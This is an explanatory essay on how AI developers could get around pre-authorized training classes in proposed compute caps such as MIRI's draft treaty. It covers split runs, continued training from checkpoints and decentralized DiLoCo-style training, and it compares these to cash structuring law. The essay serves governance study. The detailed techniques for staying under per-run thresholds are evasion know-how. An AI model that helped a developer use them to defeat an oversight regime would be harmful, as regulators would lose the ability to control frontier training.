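# How AI developers could exploit pre-authorized training classes: split runs, chained fine-tunes, distillation and affiliates

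## Pre-authorized training classes and the limits they set

A pre-authorized training class is a category of AI training that can proceed without individual approval if each run meets conditions a regulator set in advance. The idea comes up mainly in proposals to pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A pause on all machine learning would also stop medical imaging tools and student projects, so any realistic version would probably exempt some training. The simplest way to define the exemption is by size, allowing any run that uses less than a stated amount of computation.

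The regulator cares about finished models, but the rule applies to training runs. A developer could split one large run into several small ones, put the same model through several permitted rounds of further training, train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or divide the work among companies with a common owner. Every run might then fit the class, and the final model might still be one that the pause was supposed to prevent. How far a developer can do this depends on where the regulator sets the limits of the class and what it measures.

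### Approving a run and approving a class

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that uses both methods, in enough detail to show how they differ. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. The November 2025 draft has the United States and China lead a coalition of states.

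Approving training runs case by case takes a lot of work under the draft. Before a run starts, the state where it will take place reports it to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). An American and a Chinese inspector then have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or ask for changes. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, saved copies of the partly trained model, and order a halt if it sees worrying capabilities or behavior.

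Class authorization removes nearly all of this. The developer checks whether its run meets the published conditions and, if it does, begins. Planning law in many countries treats garden sheds this way. An owner can build one below a certain height without applying for a permit, while a house needs its own. The regulator can then spend its few inspectors on the runs that worry it. Small developers also benefit, because they can plan ahead and keep their code and data to themselves.

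The drawback of pre-authorized classes is that nobody reviews the individual runs. An inspector reviewing a run can respond to oddities the rules don't cover, and can stop the run halfway if the model turns out stronger than expected. With a pre-authorized class, the people who wrote the conditions must have foreseen such problems, and the developer decides, at least at first, whether its own run qualifies.

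### Why computation is the test

People must be able to check the conditions for a class before training begins. MIRI argued in a post about its thresholds that developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain. The conditions therefore can't be based on capability, even though capability is the main concern and MIRI's team would have preferred to use it.

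Forecasting does not solve this problem. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computation used to train a model and its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Companies use these laws to estimate from small experiments how a large model will turn out. MIRI pointed to two weaknesses. A loss figure has no meaning by itself, so someone would have to relate it to real abilities such as automating research. The laws also hold only for fixed algorithms and data quality, both of which keep improving.

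Computation is easier to limit because a developer has to plan it in advance and it takes specialized, expensive chips that inspectors can count. A number also leaves less to argue about than a description. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for settling such disputes with a number. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

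To see how a developer would apply the test, it helps to separate two stages of training. In pre-training, a model starts from scratch and learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a score pushes it toward whatever worked. For pre-training there is a standard rule of thumb:

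FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^11), or 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP. With twice the data, it would be about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The company knows both the parameter count and the token count before training starts. The formula is less accurate for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, in which case only the active parameters are counted. It is also less accurate for reinforcement learning, because it leaves out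 the operations the model uses to generate its attempts.

Computation is still not a good measure of danger, and the biggest problem is that algorithms improve, so a fixed cap allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the cap was set would produce as much capability as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms as well. It would also let the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would need approval from the treaty's governing council to last beyond thirty days.

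Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw growing evidence that ever-larger pre-training was reaching its limits and that companies were turning instead to inference-time reasoning, where a finished model computes for longer before it answers. A limit on training does not restrict that computation. Companies have continued pre-training since then (when Anthropic chose to slow down in November 2026, it postponed its next pre-training run), but Scher and colleagues admit that their plan depends on large training runs remaining necessary.

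### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Below those limits, any run of 10^22 FLOP or more (the Monitored Threshold) needs the inspectors' approval.

The limit for post-training is lower because of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers have released the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it can stop people from training them much further. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and allows it a tenth of the compute that a new model may use.

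Article IV(4) also lets the technical body create carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe. Any member of the governing council can veto a carve-out. Some carve-outs could permit runs above 10^24 FLOP under oversight, and others could give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a "presumption of approval".

| Training run | What the draft requires | Pre-authorized? |
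|---|---|---|
| Any run below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval | Yes, on size alone |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 | Report, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | No |
| Post-training, 10^22 to 10^23 | The same | No |
| Carve-out activity, 10^22 to 10^24 | Presumption of approval, if the technical body grants one | Partly |
| Carve-out activity above 10^24 | Oversight by the technical body, if it allows such runs | Depends on the terms |
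| Everything else above the limits | Illegal | No |

Strictly speaking, only the bottom tier is pre-authorized. Training in the middle band is legal, but each run needs two signatures. Using techniques approved on the Whitelist is necessary for permission but not sufficient.

The presumption of approval is harder to classify. It is weaker than a true class authorization because someone still receives the application and can refuse it. But if refusals were rare and reviews quick, a developer would hardly notice the difference. Article IV does not specify what evidence would overcome the presumption, or whether the American and Chinese inspectors would still have to sign. A carve-out also depends on a run's purpose, which an inspector cannot determine from a FLOP count. If a company says it is training a medical model, the inspector has to either trust the claim or check it.

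### How large these runs are

The limits are low by frontier standards. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the Strict Threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars.

The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip with a rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. Sixteen of them make the largest cluster that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab has. At full rated speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, which gives these times:

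- 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days.
- 10^23 FLOP takes 73 days.
- 10^24 FLOP takes about 730 days, or two years.

Real training never runs at full rated speed. Scher and colleagues get the same figures by assuming 50 percent utilization in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's speed. They call that realistic but optimistic. In the 16-bit format at the same utilization, all the times double. Using the 8-bit format speeds up training but doesn't increase the developer's compute allowance, because the draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

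Hardware speed also limits unmonitored training. A small unmonitored cluster can finish a free-tier run in a week, but it would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold, and MIRI thinks a run that long might be detected. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 H100s would reach it in about twelve days. The draft also forbids breaking up larger clusters to get under sixteen chips. The protection looks weaker for post-training, because sixteen chips can reach the post-training limit in 73 days.

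The free tier exists partly to leave hobbyists alone, and models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. It also exists because small training runs are hard to monitor. MIRI concedes that even a cluster of sixteen H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, and a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. One reader of MIRI's post thought that 10^20 FLOP, roughly 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and that any plan should avoid having to enforce a limit that low.

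MIRI acknowledges that the numbers are a gamble. It is betting that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms that existed before the agreement, or with 10^22 FLOP even using algorithms that somebody develops illegally later. Both bets concern the size of a training run, which the draft defines as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters. The definition does not specify when two such processes count as one run.

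### The position in December 2026

No moratorium of this kind is in force, and no government has adopted the example draft by Scher and colleagues. When they published it, they said the political will for such a moratorium did not exist. MIRI's *Summary* says that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a near miss.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already use computation thresholds to impose duties such as risk assessment and disclosure, but neither law requires developers to get permission to train. The AI Act's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively, and SB 53's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26 FLOP, according to a reader who replied to MIRI.

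The main instrument in Washington is the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates for it. CNA (2026) reported that the deadline for an internal safety team and an external auditor is the end of the year, and the deadline for minimum internal controls and a board committee meeting is the end of January 2027. The reported measures do not include limits on training.

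The nearest thing to a pause is a decision by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), who runs the company, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said the aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He still regards a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

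Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic continued smaller-scale training research. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in his notes that this work would make up for part, but far from all, of the delay. The arrangement roughly resembles a class authorization, since one kind of training is on hold while another can continue, but Anthropic drew the line itself and published no FLOP figure for it. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pre-training and would now use the time and chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would bring out a whistleblower. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement which of them is right.

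Amodei would rather future laws not use computation as the test. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants an expert agency to set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't propose specific thresholds. In a statement the same day, OpenAI's leaders suggested tiers of capability, with a metric called perplexity to measure a model's progress. Perplexity is another form of cross-entropy loss, so MIRI's complaint about loss also applies to it, because someone would still have to work out what a model with a given score can do. UA.News reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged a more basic problem, that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways.

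## What structuring is, and the argument that it defeats a cap

If a rule limits each training run but does not define where one run ends and another begins, a developer can stay under the limit by splitting its training into more runs. Bank regulators have dealt with the same problem since the 1980s, and they call it structuring.

### The law on cash reports

American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury. Congress created the reporting system in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks. Large cash transactions are legal, but a customer who doesn't want the Treasury to know about $19,000 in cash can deposit $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday.

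Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe how slowly this became a problem. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, so few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led banks to report far more, and customers became more evasive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, several federal appeals courts did not consider splitting up cash a crime. Congress made it one in October 1986. (Egan and Heim date the offense to the Patriot Act of 2001, but that law only extended it.)

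Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules by causing a bank to file no report or a false one, or by structuring a transaction. Attempting to structure a transaction or helping someone else do it is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

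*Appendix G* of the examination manual of the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, quotes the Treasury regulation that defines structuring. Under that regulation, a person structures by conducting or attempting one or more cash transactions, alone or with others, to evade the report. The amounts and the number of banks or days make no difference.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a person has to know to be guilty of structuring. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check, and it provided a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks. When he learned that banks had to file reports too, he bought a check for less than $10,000 at each of several banks.

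Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' reporting duty and had split the cash to avoid it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not enough to convict him. The penalty clause applied only to people who "willfully" broke the law, and Justice Ginsburg reasoned that this word had to require something more than the purpose of avoiding a report, which section 5324 already required. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring itself was illegal. She also rejected the government's claim that ordinary people don't structure innocently. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce her chance of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought anyone who splits up cash to avoid a report obviously knows that the law regulates cash, and so has had fair warning.

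Congress sided with Blackmun in September 1994, eight months after the decision, by removing the willfulness requirement from structuring cases. Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirement, which implies knowing about it, but not that the defendant knew splitting was a crime. In the meantime, the Department of Justice had to drop many pending cases because its agents had never collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law, and people already convicted asked courts to reopen their cases. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI would want to settle what knowledge and intent it requires before inspectors start collecting evidence.

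### The same word for computation

Egan and Heim also applied the word "structuring" to AI. They wanted cloud companies to check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computation, and expected some customers to split big projects into smaller ones below the reporting threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) called this "structured training".

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) defines "compute structuring" as splitting or modifying workloads "for the purpose of avoiding regulation". This includes consecutive runs that pass along partly trained weights, parallel runs at several providers that keep exchanging updates, and masking, where a developer disguises training as another workload, such as a weather simulation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) and *Hardware-Level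 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) use the term more narrowly, for training that a developer divides among cloud providers.

A definition that fits both cash and computation is that structuring means arranging one undertaking as several parts so that each part falls below a threshold the whole would cross. Masking is not structuring in this sense, since a disguised run can be all in one piece. For runs of c₁, c₂, … cₙ FLOP and a threshold T, the arithmetic part is:

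each cᵢ ≤ T, but c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ > T

For a set of runs to count as structuring, the inequality must hold, the runs must belong to one undertaking, and the developer must have divided that undertaking because of the threshold.

Two cash deposits of $9,500 always add up to $19,000, but training runs add up only if a later run uses something that an earlier one produced, usually its weights. Ten weak models, each trained from scratch on 10^21 FLOP, don't combine into one model trained on 10^22 FLOP. So a regulator has to know how the runs are connected as well as how large they are.

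### Avoidance, concealment and ordinary research

Splitting something to get under a threshold is often legal. In *Ratzlaf*, the Court recalled its 1873 decision about a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more. A person who owed $20 could avoid the duty by paying with two $10 checks, and the Court saw no fraud in that. It also mentioned taxpayers who gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, so that each gift fell within a separate year's allowance. The tax rules in these examples did not prohibit splitting.

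The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues may leave room for the same kind of avoidance. It bans breaking up chip clusters, but the articles that define and limit training have no similar ban on splitting runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^21 FLOP and then continues training it with another 8 × 10^21. The total is above the 10^22 threshold for approval, but the company could argue that these were two runs, each in the free tier. An inspector could reply that they were one "computational process", or point to Article I, which prohibits activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. The Article I reply is fairly weak, because the same sentence ties those activities to the ones the agreement describes. A clause against splitting runs, like those in trade law against splitting shipments, would settle the matter by making the two runs a violation if the company had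 split the training to stay in the free tier.

Concealment is a separate wrong from structuring. Section 5324 lists causing a false report and structuring as different offenses, and a developer could commit either without the other. A company might split a run openly and publish the details of every part. Another might secretly do a single run of 10^25 FLOP, which breaks the cap directly, so punishing it would not require an anti-structuring rule. Concealment and splitting will often go together, though, and false customer names or mislabeled jobs would be good evidence of why a developer split its training.

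Some people train small models because they want small models or can't afford larger ones. A university group and a company that is structuring might each have logged a hundred runs below the threshold, and the FLOP counts alone would not distinguish them. The difference is whether the runs feed into a larger model and whether the threshold influenced their size.

### Testing for purpose or for effect

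American cash law uses a purpose test, in which the regulator asks why someone divided the transaction. This protects the university group, and it also catches arrangements that the drafters never thought of, since any pattern of amounts and dates can qualify. But purpose is hard to prove. A jury can infer it from conduct, as the Court noted in *Ratzlaf*, but a developer will nearly always have a plausible engineering reason for stopping one run and starting another. The inquiry also tends to come after the event, which may be tolerable for a missing bank report, but a pause is meant to prevent certain models from being built at all.

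Under an effect test, the regulator adds up all the computation behind the finished model and compares the total with the threshold, regardless of the developer's reasons. This suits a pre-authorized class because a developer can calculate the same total before it starts. But the rule has to specify exactly which computation counts, and the test also catches developers who didn't intend to evade anything.

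Banks apply both a counting rule and a purpose rule. They add up cash by the day, so depositing $9,900 on each of two days requires no report. But *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, confirms that the same two deposits are structuring if the customer meant to avoid the report. The counting rule is simple enough for a cashier to follow, and the purpose rule covers people who exploit it.

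The two tests come apart in cases that a pause would probably produce often. Suppose the limit is 10^22 FLOP and the effect test counts everything behind each model:

| Case | Purpose test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty small runs to fit a scaling law | Not structuring | Within the limit |
| One run stopped at 95 percent of the limit | Not structuring, unless the developer plans to resume | Within the limit until someone continues it |
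| A published checkpoint continued by an unconnected laboratory | Usually not structuring | Over the limit if the sum is |
| A run split because the hardware failed | Not structuring | Depends on the total |

A laboratory fitting a scaling law trains many small models of different sizes and draws a curve through the results. Fifty runs of 4 × 10^20 FLOP total 2 × 10^22, twice the limit, but every model starts from scratch and none uses more than 4 × 10^20. Neither test should catch this. But the MIRI draft might, because its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", meaning repeated training to find the best settings. An inspector could treat the fifty runs as one such search and require approval for all of them. Their combined compute would be a poor measure of what any of the models can do, but counting it might still suit MIRI, which also wants to restrict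 research into better training methods.

A developer that stops at 95 percent of a limit has complied with it. According to the FFIEC, a bank should not assume structuring even when a customer makes two deposits of $9,900 in one week; it should first look at the customer's history. A regulator could similarly check a developer's training records. Developers commonly reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, toward zero as a run ends. If the rate was still high when the run stopped, the developer may have meant to continue. But it may instead have misjudged its budget, so a high rate justifies little more than asking the developer about it.

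Published checkpoints are the most awkward case, because they allow split training to defeat a cap without any structuring. Suppose one laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^21 FLOP and releases the weights, and another independently adds 8 × 10^21. Nobody planned a 1.6 × 10^22 model, so there was no single undertaking to divide, but the resulting model may be about as capable as if one company had trained it in a single run. A purpose test doesn't cover this case unless the second laboratory chose the checkpoint to avoid the cap. An effect test does, but it requires the second laboratory to add up the total compute, which it can do only if the first published its figure.

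Hardware often fails during long runs, so developers save checkpoints from which they can resume. If a "run" means an uninterrupted computation, the developer gets a fresh allowance after every crash, which is absurd. Adding the pieces together fixes that but raises a smaller problem, because the rule then has to specify whether repeated work counts. Suppose a company plans a run of 9.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and a crash destroys the last 4 × 10^20 FLOP of work since the previous checkpoint. After repeating that work, its chips have performed 1.02 × 10^22 operations, slightly over the limit, although only 9.8 × 10^21 of them contributed to the final weights.

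### The argument against the cap

The case that structuring defeats a cap has four premises:

1. A model's capability depends on all the computation behind it, in however many runs.
2. The pre-authorized class tests each run alone.
3. No one links the runs.
4. Splitting costs the developer less than complying with the rules or abstaining.

So the class permits what the cap forbids.

If capability follows total computation and the class limits only single runs, the text of the class already permits a model the cap was meant to forbid. Whether anyone links the runs matters when another rule counts them together or prohibits splitting, because enforcing that rule requires evidence that the runs are connected. Whether developers would bother to split runs depends on the cost. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, training thresholds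 work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trainable below the threshold remain harmless. Structuring threatens the second condition, because a model built entirely from runs below the threshold can use far more computation in total than the threshold allows for one run.

Premise 1 is too strong as stated, because inference-time reasoning also adds capability. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation when a model answers usually reduces the training computation needed by a factor of about 100. The estimate is rough because it relies on experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing regimes with training thresholds and found none that attaches duties to this later computation. But the objection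 does little to defend the cap, since it means that a developer might reach a forbidden capability with a single permitted run. The argument also requires only that more training produces a better model when everything else stays equal.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on how the rule is drafted. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer whose existing model is below a threshold. Training a better model from scratch would cross it, so the developer gives the old model further training that is also below the threshold. They found it unclear whether this would have counted under Executive Order 14110, a 2023 American order that President Trump has since revoked. The EU's AI Act instead applies an effect test by counting training cumulatively. A pause could copy that rule and make the premise false, at least when a developer simply continues training the same model. But Pistillo and Villalobos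 found the Act unclear about models that reuse a smaller model in other ways, for example by learning from its outputs.

On premise 3, somebody may well link the runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, would cost about $441 million under the constraints of the MIRI draft. Spending of that size leaves records of chips, buildings and staff, which auditors could trace much as investigators trace structured cash. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds that inspecting one site could expose the network it belongs to, and that such an operation is very unlikely to stay secret.

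This evidence is about secret operations that train at many sites at once. A company that already owns its chips and does permitted runs one after another has no suspicious purchases to explain. In the free tier it also files no reports, so an inspector starts without a list of runs. Above 10^22 FLOP, detection is more likely because inspectors see the code and data and could notice, if they look, that a run starts from the weights of the last one. In another version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a run goes ahead if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

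The objection to premise 4 is that splitting can be expensive and awkward. Heim and colleagues pointed out that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much training computation as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten cloud providers to keep each one's share below it. Kryś and colleagues think that training methods that need less communication between sites have since made parallel splitting much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. A developer could also do consecutive runs at one provider, if that provider doesn't add up their computation.

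Whether splitting is worth its cost also depends on what the developer would have to do otherwise. Ratzlaf could have paid his whole debt legally by letting a bank file a report, and where an AI rule only requires a report, few companies would spend much to avoid one. Under a pause, filing a report would not make a model above the cap legal, so a developer that doesn't split has to give up the model. Rahman's $441 million is far too much to spend to avoid a report, but a government or a large company might pay it for a model that its competitors are not allowed to build.

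## Splitting one training run into several

A developer who splits a training run can run the parts one after another, run them at the same time at sites that exchange updates, or train several models separately and combine them at the end. These methods differ greatly in how good the final model is and how much it costs to make.

### Runs in sequence

Training is a sequence of steps. In each one, the model processes a batch of data and an optimizer makes a small correction to the parameters from the previous step. Step 50,001 doesn't depend on which job or company performed step 50,000. It requires the current parameters, the optimizer's running averages of recent corrections, the learning rate and the position in the data, all of which a checkpoint can store. A second run that restores the checkpoint does essentially the same calculations as an uninterrupted run, so the finished model should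 be about as good.

Developers routinely resume training after interruptions. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B run, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses as a benchmark, had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. The run still produced one of the strongest open models of 2024.

A run that receives only the parameters from the previous run has to rebuild the optimizer's averages. Some steps are also partly wasted if each run lowers its learning rate almost to zero at the end and the next one raises it again. Both inefficiencies are small compared with the compute used in a whole run. Seferis and Fist call this sequence of runs the most straightforward and economically feasible form of structuring, because the technical workload stays almost the same and only the logistics change.

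On the same hardware, running the parts in sequence takes at least as long as the single run would have.

### Runs in parallel

Large training runs already use many chips at once. In the standard method, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes a different share of the data, and calculates a gradient, which is a list of proposed corrections with one number for every parameter. The groups then average their gradients before any of them takes the next training step.

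This works inside a data center, where the connections are extremely fast. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computation, considers training a model with 671 billion parameters over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run would need some 235,000 exchanges, so it would last around 5,000 years.

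Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to exchange far less. The name stands for distributed low-communication training, and it works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
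4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and begins the next round.

For M sites, with θ for the parameters, the update is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_site)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 0.50, and two sites move it to 0.46 and 0.44. The average decrease is 0.05, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.45. The outer optimizer has momentum, meaning that it also takes account of earlier rounds. If those rounds had lowered the parameter too, the optimizer might lower it to 0.43.

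With eight workers, Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though their models were small. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured how the result changes with model size and the number of copies, with an exchange every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of data, where a positive number means a worse model.

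| Model size | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

The penalty gets smaller as models grow, which helps a developer who wants to split a large run, but it may not keep shrinking. Based on the reported losses, the gap with four copies is a little under 0.3 percent at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues tuned the settings thoroughly only up to 2.4 billion and predicted them for the two larger models, so better tuning might narrow the gap at those two sizes.

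The negative numbers are also a little misleading, because DiLoCo with a single copy, which splits nothing, beat ordinary training at every size. The outer optimizer is therefore a useful improvement by itself, and a developer with one big data center could adopt it too. Comparing one copy with eight is a fairer way to measure how much splitting hurts performance. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one copy to eight raises the loss from 2.317 to 2.351, or 1.5 percent.

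Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so making up a 1.5 percent difference takes much more computation. Epoch AI estimates from these experiments that a developer using eight copies instead of one would need 1.5 times as much computation to get an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase in copies also multiplied the computation needed by 1.5, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much as a centralized one. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and the measurements behind it stop at eight copies.

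Later methods mostly reduce the communication further. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into groups and exchanges one group at a time while training continues, so the network never has to carry the whole model at once. With SparseLoCo, the subject of *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), each site sends only the largest changes and stores the rest to add to later updates. In its largest use so far, each site sent 64 values from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. That is 896 bits per block instead of 131,072 at 32 bits per value, a 146-fold reduction. Since the sites exchanged updates only every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full gradients at every step.

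Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) deals with unreliable hardware. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, all sites had to wait for the slowest. In this version, a central server combines updates from whichever sites are ready, if there are enough, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, the chips did useful work 40 percent of the time with conventional training and 86 percent with sixteen decoupled groups. Google's real experiments used thousands of chips at most. It reports model quality comparable to ordinary training.

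### The largest decentralized runs

Several groups have trained language models over the internet with these methods. The FLOP figures below come from the usual rule of thumb for pre-training.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
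| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 |

All four would fall in the MIRI draft's middle band, above 10^22 FLOP and below 10^24. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth as much computation as the biggest frontier models, but found that they were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. It expected bandwidth to be a smaller obstacle than finding enough chips, and doubted that these projects would reach the frontier this decade.

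*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the four. Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were training 94.5 percent of the time, over connections that a good home internet service could match. The figure was 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model trained with an earlier version of the method. Participants could join or leave during the run, and at least 70 took part in total.

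On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, slightly above the 65.6 percent scored by Meta's Llama-2-70B. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 percent to Llama's 84.3. Llama-2-70B took nearly twice as much computation, but it dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B was trained on different and partly more carefully selected data. These differences could hide a penalty from splitting, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. It shows that a split run of this size can produce a competent model, but it can't replace the measurements by Charles and colleagues as an estimate of the penalty.

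More computation does not always produce a more capable model. The Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, although Consilience had used nearly five times as much computation. Consilience's optimizer and data were different from INTELLECT-1's, so its poor result may have little to do with splitting.

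In DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. *Agora* (2026) describes the Pluralis-8B run, which avoided this by dividing the model among participants, most of whom used consumer graphics cards. Each participant runs part of the model and passes the intermediate results on, which requires constant communication. But as a model gets wider, the amount of computation grows faster than the amount of data to send, so slow connections are less of a problem for larger models. Over 40 days, the training loss stayed close to that of a centralized run. No participant ever had the complete weights, which would complicate a rule that assigns each model to one developer.

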